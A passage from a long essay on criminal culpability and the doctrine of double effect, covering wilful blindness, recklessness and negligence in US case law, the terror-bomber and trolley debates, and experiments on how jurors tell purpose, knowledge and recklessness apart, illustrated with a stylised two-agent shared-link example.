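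Trust is also partly a matter of belief. A driver who sincerely trusts that he won't hit anyone thinks the risk is low, like the man in Texas with the loaded gun. The German line therefore conflates how likely a person thinks the harm is with how much he minds it.

### Choosing not to know

*Wilful blindness* means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. For example, a courier paid a large fee to carry a suspicious package for a known drug supplier may take care not to look inside. She is not certain that it contains drugs, so she is only reckless if we rank fault strictly by awareness. Most lawyers are reluctant to let her benefit from that uncertainty.

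The *Model Penal Code* solves the problem by lowering the standard for knowledge. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. Simons finds this badly drafted. If "high" means over one half, a person could hardly be aware of the high probability and still believe the opposite. The rule also doesn't require that the person avoided finding out, so it treats a courier who couldn't have opened the package the same as one who chose not to.

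The US Supreme Court ruled on deliberate avoidance of knowledge in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had copied everything but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The court required knowledge of the infringement, but held that wilful blindness would also meet this requirement. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

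He was right about the meaning of the word, but the majority's rule makes more sense as a judgment about what the avoidance reveals. Suppose A can check the link for free. With a λ of 0.2, A's own payoff plus its weighted share of B's payoff averages 8.2 if A runs the fast job without looking, and 9.1 if it looks first and spares B when B is there. With a λ below 0.1, A would run the fast job whatever it saw, so looking neither helps nor harms it. Neither agent has any reason to cover up a status light. An agent that deliberately avoids knowing must want something else, such as being able to deny that it knew. People in experiments on strategic ignorance do turn down free information of this sort.

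Not every wilfully blind person is as bad as one who knows. The legal philosopher David Luban distinguishes a fox, who arranges his ignorance so that he can carry out his plan and deny everything, from an ostrich, who can't bear to find out and might stop if she did. They are equally unaware, so ranking people by awareness can't distinguish them.

### Is reckless force aimed at anyone?

Purpose and knowledge usually lead to the same verdict in murder cases, but American judges have had to decide whether to group recklessness with them. Under federal law, illegally possessing a gun carried a maximum sentence of ten years, but a minimum of fifteen if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. A violent felony can be any crime that involves the use of force "against the person of another". One of Charles Borden's earlier convictions was for reckless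 assault in Tennessee, and he argued that it should not count as a violent felony.

Borden won by five votes to four in *Borden v. United States* (2021). In the lead opinion, Justice Kagan wrote for four justices that using force "against" someone means directing it at them. A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates does this, and so does a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and drives into him, even though he would have preferred a clear road. A shoplifter who jumps off a balcony to escape security and lands on a customer does not. Kagan also considered the law's purpose, which was to imprison people who might deliberately use a gun to harm someone. A conviction for texting at the wheel is poor evidence that a person would do that. Justice Thomas cast the fifth vote because he thought the phrase "use of physical force" already implies an act designed to cause harm.

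Kavanaugh (2021), writing for the dissenters in *Borden v. United States*, replied that recklessness differs from knowledge only in degree. He argued that someone who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and paralyses a child has deliberately decided to endanger people, and that the child is no less a victim of force.

The calculations for the shared link support Kavanaugh's view that the difference is one of degree. As A's probability rises from 0.3 to 1, the ceiling on its λ falls continuously from 0.33 to 0.1. But the calculations don't settle the case, since Kagan could accept them and still deny that the shoplifter had used force *against* the customer. Someone can also aim at a person while being reckless about killing them, as the man with the revolver does.

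Lower courts have since ruled on cases like his. The Ninth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states, counts murder by extreme recklessness as a crime of force against another but does not count a killing by ordinary recklessness. The Eighth Circuit likewise held that *Borden* did not settle the status of second-degree murder, because ordinary recklessness is not enough for that crime. The Supreme Court (2025) added that a person can use force against another by deliberately doing nothing, as when a mother who wants her child dead watches the child drink bleach.

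Under California's assault laws, an attacker can be guilty without realising that there is any risk. The laws require only an intentional act and knowledge of facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect a blow to land. In January, the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Gomez* (2026) that assault with a deadly weapon under these laws is not categorically a crime of violence. In July, Wardlaw (2026) applied the same reasoning to a domestic violence offence in *United States v. Lopez*. Jonathan Lopez had received 67 months for possessing a gun, and his two convictions for the domestic violence offence had raised his starting score under the sentencing guidelines from 14 to 24. The court sent the case back for resentencing.

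A jury can convict someone of "assault with a deadly weapon" for mere negligence about the risk, even though the label suggests purpose. Wardlaw notes that the appeals courts disagree about whether an offender must know that his force will cause harm, or only that it is directed at another person.

### Can anyone be blamed for not noticing?

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that negligence is not culpable. They describe a father who starts his small child's bath just before a dinner party, goes downstairs to greet his guests, intending to come straight back, and forgets about the bath. The child drowns. The father thinks the danger is tiny when he leaves, because he is about to return, and he has stopped thinking about it by the time it becomes serious. He never chooses to run a serious risk, and once he has forgotten, nothing in his mind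 gives him a reason to go upstairs.

Alexander and Ferzan also object to the reasonable person standard. Someone who had exactly the father's thoughts would have forgotten too, and someone who knew all the facts would have known that the child was drowning. A jury therefore has to imagine a person who knows some of what the father didn't, and they see no principled way to decide how much that person should know.

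The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had defended blame for negligence in the 1960s. He thought it was a mistake to picture the negligent person as having a blank mind that he cannot control. A workman who throws rubble off a roof into a busy street without looking has failed to do something he could easily have done. For Hart, a court can fairly blame a person who did not take the precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, provided that this particular person, with the capacities he has, could have taken them. This test would protect the girl in the shed without excusing the workman.

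Hart's test also gives a partial answer to the puzzle about the reasonable person. The Hand formula can provide a principled limit on which warnings Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's lazy doctor should have read. The doctor should have read a warning if the harm it could be expected to prevent outweighed the burden of reading it. This works well for the doctor and for A's schedule, but less well for the father, who had all the information he needed and failed to keep it in mind.

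George Sher takes on cases like the father's in *Who Knew?* (2009). A woman leaves her dog in a hot car when she goes into a school to collect her children, gets caught up in a problem there, and forgets about the dog. Sher argues that she is responsible because her lapse comes from the attitudes and habits of mind that make her the person she is, whether or not she was aware of them at work. The difficulty is that everyone's memory fails occasionally, including the memories of people who adore their dogs. If the lapse came from a fault in how she cares about the dog, blame seems reasonable. If it came only from the way human attention works, Alexander and Ferzan have the better argument, and the case looks more like a slip. (Whether punishing such people would make others more careful is a different matter.)

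### Where indifference belongs

The philosopher Antony Duff gives the example of a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he forgot about it while in the pub. Knowing that he forgot would not comfort his bride. What people notice depends partly on what they care about, so failing to notice something can be a sign of indifference.

An A that doesn't check whether B is on the link is somewhat more likely to be indifferent to B, because agents that care have more reason to check. When the check is free, an A with a λ of 1 improves its weighted total from 7 to 9.1 by checking, while an A with a λ of 0 gains nothing. But failing to check is not a reliable sign of indifference, since an A with a λ of 1 could still overlook the schedule.

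Simons asks whether the code's four grades should also include *culpable indifference* or something like it. He notes that the drafters themselves needed the idea when they made it murder to kill recklessly with extreme indifference to human life. He takes this as evidence of a real problem with their ranking, especially because it arises in the most serious crime.

The ranking follows only the agent's probability of harm, but the agent's concern for the victim also depends on what it stood to gain. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a stranger and pulls the trigger for a laugh. If he kills, he does so recklessly, whereas the farmer who burns down his house with his grandmother inside kills knowingly. But if the insurance money is worth a thousand times as much to the farmer as the laugh is to the gunman, the upper limit on the farmer's concern for his victim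 (λ) is about 170 times higher, so the gunman is probably worse by that measure.

Negligence can likewise be worse than recklessness. An A with a λ of 0 that never thought about B would have run the fast job even if it had known B was there, whereas an A with a λ of 0.2 that gambled at 0.3 would not have. Under the code, the gambler is still more culpable. The usual legal example is a man who has sex with a woman without giving any thought to whether she consents. Many people would call him worse than a man who wondered, got it wrong and would have stopped if he had known she didn't consent.

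Alexander would rebuild the whole scheme around insufficient concern for others. He treats recklessness as a sliding scale, on which even a tiny risk can be reckless if the reason for it is bad enough. He limits blame to risks that the agent knew about, so he can measure concern by what the agent chose. Duff extends indifference to people who never noticed the risk, which means judging them by what they *would* have done. A court that convicts a man for that comes close to punishing him for a bad character, an objection that Simons put in the title of another article. The objection gives courts a good reason to be careful about adding indifference to the list, but it matters less to B, which is trying to predict A rather than punish it.

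## The doctrine of double effect: harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The law of murder treats the farmer who burns down his house with his grandmother inside much like the husband who shoots his wife for her life insurance, although only the husband needs the death for his plan to work. Under the doctrine of double effect, the same difference can decide whether an act is permissible at all. A harm that would be wrong as a means may be permissible as a side effect, if the good that comes with it is important enough and the agent has tried to keep the harm small. (This is no help to the farmer, since insurance money doesn't justify a death.)

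### From self-defence to four conditions

Augustine thought that a private person who kills to save his own life must love it too much. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas took a milder view in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*. He argued that one act can have two effects, and that a man who defends himself may intend only to save his life, while his attacker's death is "beside the intention". The force must be proportionate, so a defender who uses more than he needs acts unlawfully. Soldiers and officers of the law may intend to kill if they act for the public good and not out of private hatred.

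Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, reviews a long disagreement about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If the word covers only a person's ultimate end, Aquinas allowed killing an attacker as a means of self-defense, which the modern doctrine forbids. The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso defended this reading in 1937. Mangan replies that the exception Aquinas makes for officials, who may intend to kill, would then make no sense. It would allow them to kill for the sake of killing, yet Aquinas allows them to kill only for the common good.

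By the early seventeenth century, theologians were applying the doctrine to civilians killed in war. Many of them no longer needed it for self-defence, because they thought it lawful to intend an aggressor's death. A treatise of 1647 from Salamanca discussed it in terms general enough for the whole of moral theology, and a popular textbook by Jean-Pierre Gury, first published in 1850, gave it its modern form. In Mangan's wording, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold:

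1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The second condition is about what the agent intends, and the third is about what causes what. Acts usually meet both or neither, so short statements of the doctrine tend to merge them.

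The best-known illustration is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to divert it. In another version, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and most people think this is wrong. The worker's death is a side effect of diverting the trolley, whereas the heavy man's body is used as the means of stopping it.

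For Catholic theologians, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means has no exceptions. Secular versions only make such a killing harder to justify. One way to write them is

benefit > k × harm

where k is larger for a means than for a side effect. If k were 1 for a side effect and 10 for a means, the bystander could divert the trolley to save five people, but he would have to save more than ten before he could push the man. For an absolutist, k is infinite for a means.

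The doctrine excuses a harmful side effect only if the good achieved is large enough to justify it, though people often take it to excuse any harm that the agent did not aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain. On the shared link, A doesn't aim at B's outage when it runs the fast job to gain an extra 3, but B loses 30 from the outage, so A fails the fourth condition by a wide margin.

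In 1977 Michael Walzer added the requirement that an agent who foresees a harmful side effect must try to reduce it, and must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to do so. Suppose A's fast job were worth 100 more to it than the slow one, so that the outage might be proportionate. If B would be finished in ten minutes and waiting would lose A only 1, A should still wait. The international rules of war contain similar duties, though philosophers who use bombing as an example rarely mention them. Armed forces must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, give them effective warning of an attack unless circumstances do not permit it, and move those under their control away from military targets where they can.

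An agent who meets every condition of the doctrine is cleared of blame for the foreseen harm, but not for other wrongs. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the example of a company that makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. If the benefit to public health is large enough, the company is not to blame for those deaths, but it may still be exploiting its staff.

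### Two bombers

Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* traces the real history behind the standard wartime example. In June 1940 the British authorities required bomber crews to identify a target and aim at it, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November they were telling crews simply to aim at the centre of a city. Di Nucci notes that Catholic writers were already connecting this change with double effect during the war.

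Philosophers have reduced the two policies to two pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. A strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians who live nearby. The number of deaths is the same, and so is the probability. The causal chains are different:

Terror bomber: bombs → civilian deaths → fear → surrender

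Strategic bomber: bombs → factory destroyed → weaker enemy, with civilian deaths as a separate result of the bombs

Jonathan Bennett argued in his Tanner Lectures that the terror bomber kills civilians no more "directly" than the other pilot does, because both drop live bombs on people's heads. The difference is that the terror bomber's plan needs the deaths to achieve its goal, whereas the other pilot's plan would work just as well without them.

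### What it takes to intend a harm

The philosopher Michael Bratman used the two pilots to explain how intending a result differs from expecting it. He thinks of intentions as parts of plans. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both. But that person can't rationally *intend* to do both, because the two don't fit into one plan.

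In Bratman's 1987 version, the terror bomber plans to bomb a school, while the strategic bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. The strategic bomber has worried a lot about the children but has decided that destroying the plant matters more. Bratman describes three roles that the children's deaths play in the terror bomber's thinking but not in the strategic bomber's.

- The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He has to choose a time of day when they will be there and bombs that will do the job.
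- His intention rules out other plans that would get in its way. If moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has a reason not to move them.
- He keeps track of the result and adjusts to bring it about. If he hears in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to find them and take his bombs there.

The strategic bomber chooses bombs that will wreck the plant. If a troop movement would empty the school, that gives him no reason to cancel the movement, and he may be very glad that the school will be empty. If the children move, he doesn't follow them. He may make plans about them, but only to spare them, so Walzer's requirement suits him and not the terror bomber. An attack at night, when the school is empty, might suit the strategic bomber well but would be useless to the terror bomber.

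The pilots therefore differ in how they would act if circumstances changed, as well as in what is going on in their heads. The same is true on the shared link. Suppose B moves to a backup link. An A that earned its extra 3 from the speed of the job has no interest in the backup link, while an A that earned it from having B out of the way has a reason to flood that one too. (B can use this as evidence, if it can afford to wait and see.)

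Intention in this sense does not measure ruthlessness. Bratman accepts that the strategic bomber might have bombed the school if it had been the only target available to him. Di Nucci uses this to object to the whole example. If both pilots believe that either target would weaken the enemy, the terror bomber has made a terrible choice of target, and we can condemn him for that without the doctrine. If they have different beliefs about what would work, the strategic bomber might have done the same as the terror bomber if he had shared the terror bomber's beliefs, so it is hard to see why we should judge him less harshly.

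This is a good objection to using the example to compare the pilots' characters. But the doctrine is about what the pilots do, and someone who would steal if he were poor hasn't stolen anything. Di Nucci also replies to this point that if the pilots are morally alike and so are the results, something else must explain the difference between their acts.

He also imagines that the munitions are stored underneath the school. The children are then physically between the bombs and the target, much as the heavy man is between the trolley and the five workers, yet defenders of the doctrine would still call the children's deaths a side effect. The comparison doesn't seem quite right, because the heavy man's body stops the trolley. Without him the five would die, whereas the bombs would reach the munitions just as well without the children.

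### The argument for the doctrine

A defender of the doctrine has to show that the difference between harming people as a means and harming them as a side effect matters morally. One argument starts from Quinn's view, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), that harming people as a means involves an offensive presumption that they are available for one's purposes.

1. An agent who harms people as a means has a plan that needs the harm, while an agent who harms them as a side effect does not.
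2. An agent whose plan needs the harm treats its victims as available for its purposes.
3. People have a stronger claim against being used in this way than against suffering the same harm as a by-product.
4. So it takes a stronger justification to harm people as a means than to harm them equally as a side effect.
5. Some good ends are important enough to justify a harm as a side effect but not as a means.
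6. So some harms that would be wrong as a means are permissible as side effects.

Philosophers have attacked every part of this, beginning with whether the terror bomber's plan needs the harm.

### Does the bomber need anyone to die?

Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber's plan only requires the civilians to *seem* dead until the war is over, because the enemy will surrender if it thinks they are dead. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that the plan would still succeed if the civilians had escaped into deep shelters without their government's knowledge. If an agent intends only what its plan requires, the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone. Hardly any other killer does either, because very few plans require a person to be dead rather than absent or silent.

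Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*, after a remark by Philippa Foot that *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes at length. In her example, potholers are trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they only wanted to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death, because the death is too close to what they are aiming at. But she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would find it hard to say how close is too close.

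One reply is that the terror bomber makes the civilians seem dead *by* killing them, so their deaths are a means after all. McMahan objects that this reasoning may apply too widely. If someone can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower, followers of Aquinas would like to say that she intends to disable him and merely foresees that he will die. But by the same reasoning, she might be disabling him by killing him, which would make his death a means too.

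The two cases may not be so similar. Burns can stop an attacker before they kill him, whereas the civilians look dead because they are dead. A defender of the doctrine could also concede the flame-thrower case and say, as many theologians did 400 years ago, that people may intend to kill a murderous attacker. Neither reply helps with the potholers, because the explosion clears the exit whether or not the man survives it.

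Quinn's solution was to ask whether the agent intends to involve the victims, rather than whether it intends to harm them. He called it *direct agency* when an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and this involvement harms them. In *indirect agency*, the agent either intends nothing for the victims or intends something that doesn't contribute to their harm. The terror bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit the civilians, as the potholers intend to blast the man out of the hole, so both are direct agents even if they deny wanting anyone dead. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

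The definition covers far too much as it stands. McMahan imagines someone who asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows. Lightning has a one-in-a-million chance of striking the uncle, and it does. The nephew has involved his uncle in his plans, and the uncle has died as a result, so this seems to be harmful direct agency. A court that summons someone for jury duty also involves her in its plans in a way that limits her freedom.

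Quinn had anticipated cases like these and limited his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. Asking an uncle to close some windows violates no right, so the principle doesn't condemn the nephew. McMahan then changes the nephew's motive. The nephew is now the heir, and he sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him, because he thinks such a safe plan is worth trying. This seems much worse, but he still violates no right that exists independently of his intention, so Quinn's principle can't distinguish him from the innocent nephew.

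Fischer and colleagues raise the opposite objection to Quinn, using a case in which the agent does violate a right. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, so he lies to Sam to get him to leave for a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan, wronged him slightly by lying, and so caused his death, but nobody would class Jack with the terror bomber. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the aspect of Sam's involvement that helped Jack, which was his absence from the library. But that reply would also exempt the terror bomber, who was helped by the civilians *seeming* dead. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs an account of closeness.

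Restricting the principle to harm that the agent foresees would deal with Jack, but not with the two nephews, who foresee the same risk. Bratman's three roles are better at distinguishing them. The innocent nephew would call his uncle in if the storm got worse, while the other would probably send him to close another window. The roles don't fully solve Bennett's problem, since a terror bomber who had already fooled the enemy would have no reason to go back for survivors. In practice, though, he has to plan for deaths because he has no other way to make people appear dead.

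### The loop

Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a trolley case that separates the doctrine's second and third conditions. In it, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track behind the five workers. If the bystander diverts the trolley, it will hit a man on the loop who is heavy enough to stop it. If he weren't there, it would run round the loop and kill the five from the other side. Thomson thought a few extra metres of track could hardly make it wrong to turn the trolley. But the five survive only because the trolley hits the one, so his death looks like a means.

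Frances Kamm's answer is the *doctrine of triple effect*, which distinguishes doing something *in order to* bring about an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Suppose you give a party for fun, but you wouldn't give it if you didn't expect your guests to feel indebted and help clean up. You give it *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel that way. In the same way, Kamm argues, the bystander turns the trolley in order to stop it hitting the five from the front. This creates a new threat from behind, and he goes ahead only because he knows that the man on the loop will block it. So the man's death can help to save the five without the bystander intending it.

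Bratman's roles for intention make this distinction seem less like a trick of wording. Suppose the man starts to climb off the track before the bystander has touched the switch. A bystander who acts in order to hit him now has a reason to keep him there, whereas Kamm's bystander has only lost his reason to turn the trolley. Some people in the bystander's place would presumably reason the first way and others the second, and the layout of the track doesn't determine which.

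Under Kamm's distinction, turning the trolley meets the second condition but fails the third, because the five survive by means of a death. *Terrorism and Several Moral Distinctions* (Kamm 2006) lists the difference between intention and foresight separately from the difference between means and side effect. Anyone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley has to decide which of these differences matters.

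### Is it worse to be used than ignored?

The children who live next to the munitions plant might wonder why they should prefer the strategic bomber to the terror bomber. The strategic bomber doesn't use them, but he still considers destroying the plant worth their deaths. The best answer is probably that he gains nothing from their being there, and would be at least as well off if nobody had ever built the school. The terror bomber needs victims, so he benefits from the children's existence in a way that they have a special reason to resent.

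Soldiers who sacrifice themselves are a useful test of this idea. Mangan cites Eleazar, a fighter in the First Book of Maccabees, who killed a war elephant from underneath because he thought the enemy king was riding it, knowing it would fall on him. His death was a side effect, since being crushed did nothing to kill the elephant. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is different, because he uses his body to shield the others. Defenders of the doctrine have often said that he merely foresees his death. Shelly Kagan replied that if somebody else pushed him onto the grenade, we would say at once that this person intended to harm him as a means. It would be odd if the harm stopped being a means because the soldier jumped.

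Kagan seems to be right about that, so the doctrine can't be what makes the sacrifice permissible. But Quinn's idea explains it easily, because the soldier has made himself available and nobody has presumed anything about him.

Reibetanz (1998) raises a harder problem for Quinn. People can perform some of the acts that the doctrine is supposed to permit for the same reasons that Quinn finds objectionable when harm is a means. If those reasons make an act wrong, these acts are also wrong on his account. A defender could accept this result, but would have to give up some of the examples that made the doctrine attractive.

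### Should the pilot look inward?

Thomson rejected the idea that an agent's reasons can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, sets out her argument with two pilots who each bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital. One wants to destroy the facility. The other wants to kill the children, and bombs the facility because that will make the biggest explosion. If one of the pilots asked us whether he may drop his bombs, under the doctrine we would have to answer that it depends on why he would be doing it. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson wrote. She thought that he should look at the facts about the war, the facility and the hospital, and that his motives are irrelevant.

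Although Kamm invented the doctrine of triple effect, she agrees with her here. Kamm thinks the children have no right to have the pilot act for a good reason. If one pilot may carry out the raid, the children can't point to anything that happens to them as a reason why the other should not.

T. M. Scanlon holds a similar view and also explains why intentions seem to matter. They show what was wrong with how someone decided what to do. This is a judgment about the agent, not about whether the act was permissible. He thinks we can condemn terror bombing without mentioning intentions, by using a rule for war under which armies may use deadly force only if it is very likely to bring a military advantage, such as destroying enemy weapons, and only if they minimise the expected harm to civilians and keep it proportionate. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes,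 questions whether this rules out terror bombing. An enemy surrender also seems to be a military advantage, and a terror bomber could claim that he had killed no more civilians than were needed to bring it about.

In reply to Thomson and Kamm, McMahan denies that anyone has to inspect their own motives. People who want to act rightly usually settle what they may do before they form an intention. But the terror bomber already has a reason, and he needs to know whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. He may not, since everyone in the debate agrees that frightening a government doesn't justify killing children. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, also thinks that Thomson has misread the doctrine. He restates it by distinguishing types of act from particular acts, so that permission no longer depends on the character of the person acting.

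The other reply appeals to consistency, since most of these critics believe that killing someone is worse than letting them die. McMahan imagines an innocent man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save him only by firing a gun that would break several of your bones, so you are permitted to let him die. His organs would save several other people, but the murderer might damage them. You could prevent that by shooting him in the head first. He would die at the same time anyway, so he can't complain that he is worse off, yet it seems plainly wrong to kill him. If the fact that you are killing him rather than letting him die can make the act wrong when it makes no difference to him, Kamm can't dismiss the pilot's intention on the grounds that it makes no difference to the children.

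This doesn't prove that intention matters, but it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that it couldn't. Thomson's argument is strongest when the pilots have only one bombing run to make. If the raid on the facility is justified and the only available pilot hates the children in the hospital next door, it would be strange to call the raid off. But if the hospital survives, the pilot who wanted to kill the children will want to turn round, and the other will go home. A commander who is approving a plan rather than a single release of bombs therefore has to know what the pilot intends.

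### Equal deaths, unequal verdicts

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, object more simply that neither raid is worse if both pilots kill the same number of people and shorten the war by the same amount. Bennett thought this made the doctrine peculiar. Normally, intending one thing is worse than intending another because the first thing is itself worse, but here defenders of the doctrine don't have to claim that the terror bomber's results are any worse.

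Most consequentialists therefore accept that terror bombing would be right if it produced the greatest good. Many people take that as a reason to reject consequentialism. Some consequentialists reply that our intuitions about such cases have no special authority. Joshua Greene, for example, considers people's reluctance to push the heavy man irrational. An appeal to common moral belief won't persuade someone who has already discounted it, so this part of the argument is usually left unresolved.

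Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre make a related complaint that doesn't depend on consequentialism. They argue that proportionality is too vague to give guidance, and that once we spell out what justifies a particular harm, the doctrine adds nothing. This is persuasive about medicine. The usual example is morphine for a dying patient, but doctors and researchers have found that careful doses of opioids rarely hasten death, so there is normally no harmful side effect to excuse. If there were, the patient's consent would surely matter more than the structure of the doctor's plan. The complaint is less persuasive about the two pilots, because their raids have the same harms and benefits, so if one raid is worse, something other than proportion has to explain why.

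Consequentialists also have their own reason to care about the difference. Terror bombers try again when a raid kills no one, so over many raids they would probably kill more children than strategic bombers who started with the same forecast. This supports a rule of thumb about dangerous agents, but it doesn't show that one of two equally deadly raids was wrong.

McMahan reports that the doctrine has gone from a consensus among moral philosophers to a minority position in about forty years. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he saw several younger authors dismiss it in a footnote.

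### One line where the law has several

The doctrine sorts harms by their place in the agent's plan, and criminal law sorts them mainly by how aware the agent was of the risk. The two systems fit together like this:

| The agent's awareness | The agent aims at the harm | The harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Practically certain of it | Purpose | Knowledge |
| Aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk | Purpose | Recklessness |
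| Unaware of a risk it should have noticed | Not possible | Negligence |

The doctrine separates the table's left column, intended harm, from its right column, harm as a side effect. The law has only one grade of intended harm, which covers even the nephew who hopes for lightning when the chance of a strike is one in a million. It has three grades for side effects, and English lawyers treat the highest as a kind of intent, which they call oblique intent.

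The strategic bomber and the reckless driver are therefore in the same column, although the bomber is far more certain that someone will die. The Salamanca treatise did require a stronger reason for acting when the bad effect was more certain, and Gury repeated the rule two centuries later. Probability therefore matters by degrees under the fourth condition, much as it does in the Hand formula. Aquinas also had something like negligence. In the article after the one on self-defence, he says that a man who kills by chance is not guilty if he was doing something lawful and took due care, but may be guilty of murder if he did not take enough care.

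The doctrine is about whether someone may act, whereas the legal grades describe the state of mind of someone who has caused a harm. By the American definitions, the strategic bomber kills the children knowingly. To defend himself, he would have to show that the killing was justified, and the doctrine is one account of when it is. The definitions of recklessness and negligence already include justification, because they require the risk to be unjustifiable.

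American judges have sometimes relied on the doctrine's distinction between intended and foreseen harm. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that terminally ill patients should be able to have a doctor's help in ending their lives. Chief Justice Rehnquist cited double effect to explain why doctors could still give pain relief that might hasten death, and could sedate dying patients into unconsciousness when nothing else relieved their pain. Timothy Quill, the doctor named in the case, and two colleagues objected that doctors who sedate patients in this way also withdraw life-sustaining treatment in order to hasten death. They argued that the doctrine, applied consistently, would forbid the practice Rehnquist had used it to defend.

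## How well people tell the grades apart

Jurors may have only an afternoon and a page of definitions to decide whether a killing was knowing or reckless, a distinction lawyers can spend years on. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), by Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, gives the example of Colorado, where a knowing killing carried a mandatory sentence of sixteen to forty-eight years and a reckless one carried two to six years, or probation. The drafters of the *Model Penal Code* assumed that ordinary people could tell the four grades apart and would punish them in the code's order, but hardly anyone tested this for about fifty years.

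### Thirty stories about John

Shen and colleagues wrote thirty very short stories in which a man called John causes some harm, from a ruined piece of junk mail to a death. Each story had five versions, which differed only in a middle sentence about John's state of mind. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two riders crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there because he wants to get on with his carpentry, although he is aware of a substantial risk that someone will hit them. In the other versions, he is purposeful, knowing, negligent or blameless.

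In all, 1,326 American adults took part online. In the main experiments, each person read only one version of any story. Earlier researchers had shown people every version of a story together, which makes the differences easy to notice, but their results still conflicted. Paul Robinson and John Darley's participants assigned punishments that followed the code's order, whereas 46 students tested by Laurence Severance and colleagues could reliably distinguish only intent from negligence.

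In the first experiment, 196 people read the stories without any legal definitions and rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They punished purpose most, negligence much less and blameless conduct least, and this held from the mildest harms to the worst. Knowledge and recklessness fell between purpose and negligence, with almost the same ratings. Those ratings differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of them the reckless John got the harsher rating. Giving other participants the definitions, even keeping them on the screen throughout, made no real difference.

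To find out whether the participants had missed the difference or had seen it and thought it unimportant, Shen and colleagues asked another 201 people to match each story to a definition. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reprints the full results. Each row shows how participants labelled one kind of story, in per cent.

| The story described | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Blameless |
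|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 9 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Recklessness | 5 | 42 | 40 | 12 | 1 |
| Negligence | 2 | 5 | 31 | 48 | 15 |
| Blameless | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 88 |

The participants did much better than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. But they called the reckless stories "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless".

The stories themselves don't seem to be the problem. Nine professors of criminal law read all 150 versions and labelled 84% of them as Shen and colleagues had intended, so people can evidently learn the distinction. In a final experiment, 150 people did a short sorting exercise before they rated punishments, but even those who had sorted at least three quarters of the stories correctly did not punish knowledge significantly more than recklessness.

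### Better wording

Ginther and colleagues suspected that the wording of the definitions caused some of the confusion, and tested this with 1,613 new participants. The original definition of recklessness said that a person "consciously disregards" a risk. The definition of knowledge didn't include this phrase, although someone who acts despite being practically certain of a harm disregards an even bigger risk. The researchers removed the phrase and simplified the definitions in a few other ways. With the new definitions, participants identified 47% of reckless stories, up from 40%, and 63% of negligent ones, up from 48%, but 78% of blameless ones, down from 88%.

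Changing the stories helped more. Participants correctly labelled reckless versions 42% of the time when John "realizes it is very likely" that the harm will occur, and 70% of the time when he realises only that there is "some risk". Across all the revised wordings, accuracy on recklessness reached 59% on nine stories, which Ginther and colleagues had picked partly because people found knowledge and recklessness easier to tell apart in them.

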